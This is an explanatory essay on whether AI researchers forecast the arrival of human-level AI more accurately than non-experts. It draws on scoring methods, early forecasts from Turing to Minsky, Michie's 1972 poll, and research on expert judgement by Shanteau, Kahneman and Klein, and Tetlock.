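# Whether experts forecast AI timelines better than non-experts

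## What it means to forecast AI better than others

A timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, either as a date or as a probability by a date. Most attention goes to human-level AI, which could do roughly what people can do intellectually. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions differ. People have published such forecasts since 1950, and the dates differ by decades. The forecasts come from researchers who build AI systems and executives who sell them, as well as from economists, journalists and hobby forecasters. Anyone who uses these forecasts has to decide whether to give a date more weight because it came from an AI researcher.

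Governments and companies mostly act as though experts forecast AI better than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey built around the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Whom policymakers believe also affects what they need to prepare for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047. It also cites laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave very little time to prepare. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds no single group that can settle the matter, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

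One person forecasts AI better than another if they are more accurate when both answer the same questions at the same time and are scored by the same rule. Few comparisons meet all of these conditions.

### Who the experts and the others are

An AI expert is someone who researches AI or builds it professionally, but what these people know varies widely. Published AI researchers are the broadest group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in top-tier AI venues. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), argues that these people are well placed to make educated guesses because they are familiar with the technology and its past, but concedes that their expertise is in AI research. A reviewer at 80,000 Hours argues that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across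 the whole field.

A much smaller group aims at human-level AI directly. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public statements made since 2000 and found a median predicted date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists, who write about the long-run future, and 2101 for everyone else. The figures are rough because the statements span at least twelve years, but pooling AGI researchers with other AI researchers hides a gap of nearly two decades. The gap need not reflect superior knowledge. If mainly optimists take up AGI research, the field will lean towards early dates even when the wider population's judgements are unbiased.

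Company staff and executives both see models before the public does, but executives also have a motive to talk up their products, since they raise money on them. The two groups are therefore worth treating separately. Murphy and colleagues found that industry members of their panel differed little from its academics, while the panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the big laboratories. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts had mostly underestimated progress and company leaders had slightly overestimated it, a difference that would be hidden if both were averaged together in a single score for "experts".

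Specialists in other fields, such as economists and policy researchers, often have a different event in mind. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Forecasting studies also use the term "domain expert" for a participant recruited for their knowledge of the subject in question, so a climate scientist is a domain expert on carbon capture but a layperson on AI.

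Superforecasters are generalists who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually without AI expertise. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) notes that one can find experts by reading résumés, but can find skilled forecasters only by tracking their accuracy.

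It therefore makes little sense to group superforecasters with the general public as "non-experts". The general public here means survey respondents chosen for neither AI knowledge nor forecasting record. On Murphy and colleagues' panel, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Many members of the public have no firm view. For example, the Pew Research Center found that 28% of US adults were unsure how AI would affect the criminal justice system. Journalists are harder to classify, since they may get their forecast dates from the researchers they interview, and AI Impacts has no separate figure for them.

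### Accuracy, spread and distribution

Studies of these groups compare three things. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened, spread is how much the members of a group disagree with one another, and distribution is how many of them favour each date, such as the 2030s or the 2050s. Researchers can measure spread and distribution as soon as a survey closes, but they can't measure accuracy until the outcome is known. This is probably why they so often use spread and distribution in place of accuracy. The familiar claim that experts do no better than other people began as a finding about distribution.

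An invented example separates distribution from accuracy. Suppose that in 2000 a pollster asks researchers and journalists when AI will manage each of three tasks, and the median answers are these:

| Task | Year it happened | Researchers' median | Journalists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a novel | 2005 | 2006 | 2024 |
| Run a hotel's bookings | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Repair a car | 2025 | 2024 | 2006 |

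Both groups gave the dates 2006, 2015 and 2024, so charts of their dates would look identical. But the researchers never missed by more than a year, while the journalists twice missed by 19 years.

This mistake is easy to make with real collections of forecasts, because people who seem to be predicting the same event are often predicting different ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two examples from interviews about human-level AI. The researcher Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. Even when two people agree on the event, one may give the year when AI becomes more likely than not and the other the year when it is almost certain.

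If both groups answer the same question, in the same words and at the same time, and their answers have identical distributions, they must tie. Something close to this happened in spring 2026, when the panel's organisers asked in what year most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Whatever the correct year turns out to be, the errors of those two medians can differ by at most three years. But two groups can tie whether both know a great deal or neither knows anything. AI Impacts treats similar dates from experts and laypeople as only weak evidence against expertise, partly because laypeople may have got their dates from experts.

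It is also easy to read too much into the spread of forecasts. If five forecasters date the same event to 2015, 2020, 2030, 2045 and 2070, the earliest and latest dates are 55 years apart, so we know before the event that at least one forecaster is wrong by more than 27 years. But the same spread is compatible with a median that is exactly right, if the event comes in 2030, or 30 years off, if it comes in 2060.

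Experts actually disagree about as widely as in the example. Murphy and colleagues asked their experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Across all questions that let panelists express uncertainty, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

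Disagreement among forecasters can sometimes reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the best AI system's rank in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible rank fell within more than half of them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Carlini's respondents were poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Large crowds can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions with known outcomes on four forecasting platforms. In that study, crowd probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic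 bias in some highly consequential areas.

A useful forecaster is well calibrated and also gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that do not. Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, but those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. For a forecast *f* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (*f* − *o*)², averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 20%, and it happens. The first scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the second scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.36 and 0.04, and the second would have done better, so one question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The University of Virginia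 Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that the scale runs from 0, for being certain and right every time, to 1, for being certain and wrong every time. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p*, but reports *f*, can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the term (*f* − *p*)², which is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that this isn't true when forecasts are scored by plain distance from the outcome, because a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely would then do best by announcing 100%.

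Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the scoring formulas and the difficulty of the questions vary. Atanasov and Himmelstein use a version that doubles the result, so 0.16 becomes 0.32. Superforecasters scored 0.086 on ForecastBench, a running test that sets them against AI models. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports the same score for 16 US Senate races, but the match is a coincidence. It is more informative to compare the superforecasters' Senate score with that of the betting market Polymarket, whose prices for the same races on the same day scored 0.101. (Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result.) Both Senate scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win would have made them 0.108 and 0.130, so one race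 in sixteen could worsen the superforecasters' average by a quarter.

### Single forecasters and group medians

Combining forecasts usually improves them. The midpoint between the forecasters who said 60% and 20% is 40%, which scores 0.36 if the event happens, while their separate scores average 0.40. If the event does not happen, the midpoint scores 0.16 and their separate scores average 0.20. The midpoint is 0.04 better either way because, once squared, a large miss and a small one add up to more than two misses of their average size.

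When a group forecasts a date, at least half of its answers fall on or before the median, and at least half fall on or after it. If the event happens after the median date, everyone who gave that date or an earlier one missed by at least as much as the median did. The same is true of everyone who gave that date or a later one if the event happens before it. So the median equals or beats at least half the group on every question. Few individuals are in the more accurate half every time, so over many questions the median tends to be more accurate than most of them.

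Taking the median of a group's forecasts can improve accuracy substantially. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* That is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who is more accurate than five in six of the others. But the median doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, so if the whole group expects progress to be slower than it is, the median forecast will be too slow as well.

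A fair test compares medians with medians and individuals with individuals, because the median of a survey of 2,778 researchers has an advantage over a single columnist that doesn't come from knowledge of AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected for this reason to a comparison of single AI models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The choice can change the result considerably. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs finished almost level, with no statistically significant difference, but people took the top four places in the individual ranking.

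Medians can also mislead when a survey is repeated. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that a group's forecast can move because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

### Waiting for the outcome

Researchers can't score a forecast until the event has occurred or the forecast's date has passed. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, only 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results. Researchers have devised substitutes to use in the meantime, including methods described by Atanasov and Himmelstein that score each person by how close they are to the group's consensus. These methods may help identify skilled forecasters, but they are not well suited to testing experts, because an expert who was alone in correctly predicting something would score badly.

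Occasionally a question can be settled before its deadline. The question about the Millennium Prize Problems ran to 2040, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Todd contrasts this with the much later dates that researchers had given. If the panel's organisers count the solution as a yes, an expert who said 30% will score 0.49 on the question, and one who said 81% will score 0.04.

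## Predictions from 1950 to the 1980s and how they turned out

The target dates of the earliest dated forecasts about AI have all passed, and the best-known of these forecasts came from founders of the field. Alan Turing had worked out the theory of the digital computer before anyone built one. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first programs to prove theorems, and Marvin Minsky helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, is the least clear case of an AI expert, since he wrote about thinking machines more than he built them.

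Later writers often quote these forecasts out of context or with the wrong date. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals. The table below uses the original wording. The first two rows are from Turing (1950) and from a talk that Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Forecaster | Wording | Date given | Outcome |
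|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of telling machine from person | About 2000 | Happened between 2023 and 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Did not happen |
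| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Did not happen by the 1990s |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen; Minsky denied saying it |

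### Turing's five-minute conversation

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool the average interrogator at least 30% of the time in five-minute games. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that this figure was only a forecast, though people often take it for the test's pass mark. According to the paper, Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

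Language models passed Turing's 30% mark about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with their best prompt. Each interrogator spoke to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's version, where the interrogator can compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the harder version. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% with minimal instructions. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%, so Turing's mark was not far above what a very crude program can do.

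The machines that reached Turing's threshold were much larger than he expected. He specified about a billion bits of memory. Llama 3.1, which interrogators took for the human in 56% of games, has 405 billion parameters and so needs at least 400 times as much memory.

In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing gave a much later date than he had in 1950. He thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He may have had a longer and tougher test in mind. But interrogators in the 2025 study could ask whatever they liked, and if their games count, Turing's 1950 date was about 25 years too early and his 1952 date at least 27 years too late.

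### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957, so his ten-year deadline was November 1967. He made four dated predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints with long extracts from the talk. His chess prediction was the clearest, and it came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution of 2026 certainly qualifies, almost 59 years after the deadline, though someone with a lower bar for importance could choose an earlier date.

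His other two predictions are too vague to score. He expected critics to accept computer music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but did not specify which critics or how many. In the same talk he mentioned that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions interesting. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychology had not developed that way by 1967, but a defender could stretch the phrase "qualitative statements" to cover many theories.

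Not everyone believed Simon at the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection by someone who had read the articles on the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The recollection may be unreliable, since people tend to remember their doubts as firmer than they were, and it puts the talk in the wrong year. Still, knowing chess was plausibly more useful for judging the forecast than knowing how to program a computer.

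Writers usually date Simon's remark about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This reading seems too generous to Simon. People would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at everything, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off leaving the typing to him. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs but not his forecast about what machines could do, which was wrong by either deadline.

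### Good and Minsky on human-level machines

Good kept revising his dates. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times the money would then produce a machine that matched a baby, and a little more would produce one that matched a baby Newton. People could educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten.

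By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. That central date was 16 years later than the one he had given eight years earlier. No such machine existed by 2004, the end of his range.

In 1961, Minsky thought that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967, he thought that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. The much more extreme date in the last row of the table comes from a quotation attributed to him in a *Life* article by the journalist Brad Darrach. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997.

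Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so the dispute depends on whose account is more credible, and Darrach was an unreliable reporter. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot his article was about, and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without help, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

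Minsky's own memory may not be reliable either. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no sign of Minsky endorsing this before 1981. It is fairest to judge Minsky by the 1967 forecast, which he wrote himself and which was also wrong.

These founders seem to have misjudged which tasks were hard. Many believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thought. They also had little experience of getting machines to do what people find easy. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, observed that every adult is a grandmaster at moving around a room and handling objects, and after a lifetime of practice no longer notices the difficulty. He called robotics research "a swift and certain cure" for overlooking it. Conversable Economist suggests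 that the people with the most expertise may also be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its challenges.

### Hubert Dreyfus, the sceptical philosopher

Hubert Dreyfus did not work on AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate its AI programme under Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs could not reproduce three things that people rely on: a background awareness of what they are not attending to, a sense of which features of a situation are essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and concluded that programmers could manage only two. He wrote that significant progress on the other two would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain.

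Dreyfus was right that early successes would not carry over to harder problems. A year later, an official US committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the government stopped funding the work. During the 1970s, AI researchers came to accept that their methods worked only on carefully simplified problems. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons.

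Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, lists the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. By Wollowski's account, neural networks running on digital computers already outperformed people in all of them except problem solving, and the Millennium Prize solution of 2026, also produced on digital computers, makes that exception hard to defend.

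Dreyfus can be defended on the grounds that he was really objecting to the hand-written rules of the 1960s, which Muehlhauser thinks is clear from other parts of the report, and that neural networks are inspired by the brain. This defense doesn't cover chess, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching ahead through possible moves, as the programs of the 1960s had done. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert had already attacked Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, calling it muddled.

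Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, had reached a view similar to Dreyfus's four years earlier, so Dreyfus's example does not show that outsiders forecast AI better than insiders. Shannon suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer whose individual components have no easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

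Outsiders disagreed with one another at least as much as insiders did. The librarian Mortimer Taube was as sceptical as Dreyfus, but he relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal logic, without explaining why it would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told his audience that he was no expert on computers. He listened to McCarthy and Minsky in 1961 and was "not at all converted". Darrach, however, believed even more than the researchers were telling him.

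Dreyfus also gave no dates, and his score would have depended heavily on the deadline. If Simon had put the chance of a computer chess champion at 90% and Dreyfus at 10%, then with a deadline of 1967, Simon's Brier score would have been 0.81 and Dreyfus's 0.01. With a deadline at the end of 1997, their scores would have been swapped. Dreyfus was more than lucky, because he had studied the programs and gave specific reasons that mostly held up. But people remember him because he turned out to be right, and one critic picked in hindsight can't show that non-experts as a group had an advantage.

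### What other researchers expected in 1972

By 1972, most AI researchers did not share the founders' optimism. Michie reported a poll from that year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number of people who chose each answer. These add up to 63, so four people apparently skipped the question.

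| Answer | Year implied | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | 41% |

Only 17 of the 63 respondents (27%) expected human-level AI within 20 years. Nobody chose five years, which would have meant 1977, a date within the range Darrach had attributed to Minsky. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, 42 years after Simon's deadline and 44 years after the date Good gave in 1962.

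The 17 were wrong, and the 20 who chose 50 years were probably too early as well, judging by the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. By that standard, the 26 who chose more than 50 years have been right so far, but their answer was also the easiest to get right because it covered both "never" and every year after 2022.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the poll worked, including whether Michie ran it himself. The options were also coarse, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that people who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The respondents had seen 16 years of slow progress since Dartmouth, so their answers don't show what researchers believed in 1957. Nobody asked laypeople the same question, so the poll can't show that experts knew better than they did. It does show that Simon's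 and Minsky's views were a poor indication of what their colleagues thought.

### Why the bold dates are the ones people remember

Most researchers never published a date. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, and suspects that sceptics had less motive to write about it than optimists. Michie's poll illustrates how much this could distort the record. In that poll, 73% of respondents did not expect human-level AI by 1992. If only the 17 most optimistic respondents had published their answers, a historian would find 17 wrong forecasts and might conclude that the entire field had expected human-level AI by that date.

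Something like this seems to have happened. Grace counted 63 predictions in the poll but only 11 others from before 1980 in the main database of published AI forecasts. Stuart sorted the database's predictions into the poll's five categories and found that they still leaned clearly towards earlier dates.

AI Impacts estimates that voluntary public statements give median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. It also estimates that optimists' tendency to enter the field makes researchers' predictions around two decades earlier. A poll of researchers avoids only the first bias, so even Michie's respondents may have leaned towards early dates.

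Among public forecasts, the bold ones are also better remembered. Turing's 1950 forecast is famous, but few people know of the hundred years he mentioned on the radio. Writers still repeat the *Life* quotation decades after Minsky disowned it. They are less likely to quote the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 expected a period in which people and computers would think in partnership before machines could do much alone. He guessed that this period might last 15 years, but said it could be "10 or 500".

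### Caution in the 1980s

Researchers became more careful after the early 1970s. By one account, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 he was giving a range of five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated from hardware trends to predict when computers would match it.

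AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, mostly because of expert systems, which imitated specialists' decisions in narrow areas. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough towards genuine intelligence. Patrick Winston, one of the researchers interviewed for it, feared that "romantic expectations" would again end in disappointment.

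Two years later, a panel of senior AI scientists warned that inflated hopes could bring on an "AI winter", a term they introduced for the resulting collapse. The market for expert systems did slump towards the end of the decade. The panel was right to be more cautious than the magazine's opening, but it gave no date, so nobody can score its warning against the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s.

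## Research on expert judgement and what it implies for AI dates

Psychologists were testing expert judgement in other fields while the founders of AI were publishing their forecasts. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information that the clinicians had. Findings like this gave people a reason to doubt AI researchers' dates before anyone had compared those dates with other people's.

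### When experience makes people skilled

Other researchers studied experts who were plainly highly skilled, such as chess grandmasters, who can spot the most promising moves almost at once. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the findings differed because researchers who found poor judgement had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, while those who found skill had mostly studied experts in subjects that stay the same, such as physics.

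Shanteau found genuine expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. Shanteau's list of the features that help or hinder experts runs roughly as follows:

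| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
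| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions |
| They can break the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Forecasting the date of human-level AI belongs mostly in the right-hand column. The technology keeps changing, the event will happen at most once, and researchers such as Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson define "human-level AI" differently.

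Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other people whose intuitions work well. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions that must both hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have learned those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

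Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, partly from signs that had not yet reached the medical literature. Stock traders get feedback just as quickly, but a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it, so traders have little to learn from that feedback. Larrick and Feiler likewise argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people can learn accurate lessons from experience only if the task is predictable.

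Confidence does not make a judgement reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts on a much larger scale. Over about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert gave a probability for each. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%,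 or higher.

Published counts of Tetlock's forecasts differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give 82,361, while the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* gives 28,000. The larger figure probably includes all three probabilities from each forecast, since a third of it is about 27,500.

The experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor. The experts barely beat a rule that gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and they lost to a rule that assumed recent trends would continue. More sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that the experts did little or no better than well-informed outsiders. Those outsiders included professionals forecasting outside their own fields, so they were more like superforecasters than the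 general public.

People often remember only the least flattering of these comparisons. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, still describes the specialists as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. Random guessing does terribly on easy questions, so leaving them out makes experts look worse. This is a reasonable defence of experts on matters where they agree, but it doesn't help AI researchers much, because they have never agreed on a date.

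Tetlock also found that a forecaster's style of thinking predicted accuracy. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field. If the same is true of AI, the least reliable dates may come from researchers committed to a single theory of how to build human-level AI.

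Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting was impossible. Later evidence suggests that they went too far. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and how likely various borders were to change. These were the average Brier scores:

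| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly better, mainly because they better distinguished the countries that would declare a bomb from those that would not. The difference on borders was small enough that it could be due to chance. But the study included only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three of the countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The researchers calculated that an Iranian bomb before 2022 would have increased the specialists' lead, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

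### How tournaments identified superforecasters

Tetlock's original experts had little incentive to do their best, because he had promised them anonymity. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a later forecasting competition, which IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, generally about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

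Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they put the top 2% of their forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although some of the experts consulted had expected them to. They would have fallen back if their earlier success had been luck. In the second year, their averaged forecasts easily beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

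Part of this may be due to the elite teams, since teamwork also made ordinary forecasters about 10% more accurate. Still, the tournament gave good evidence that some people consistently forecast better than others. The project's biggest gain, about 35%, came from statistical methods of combining forecasts.

The tournament did not establish that generalists forecast better than experts, though people often cite it as proof. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the research consultancy Arb (2022) looked for studies that compared the two and found surprisingly few. It also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by 30%. The winning forecasts came from a statistical method that combined the forecasts of superforecasters and many ordinary forecasters, while the analysts used an internal prediction market,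 where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. When outside forecasters also used a market, the two groups did about equally well. Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

### Armstrong and Sotala's argument

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala applied this research to AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). (The Armstrong who reviewed Tetlock's book is a different person.) They start from the premises that experts become good at forecasting when they get feedback, and that nobody gets feedback on the date of human-level AI because it has never existed. They conclude that AI experts should have no special skill at predicting when it will arrive. The only feature on Shanteau's list that they thought clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors.

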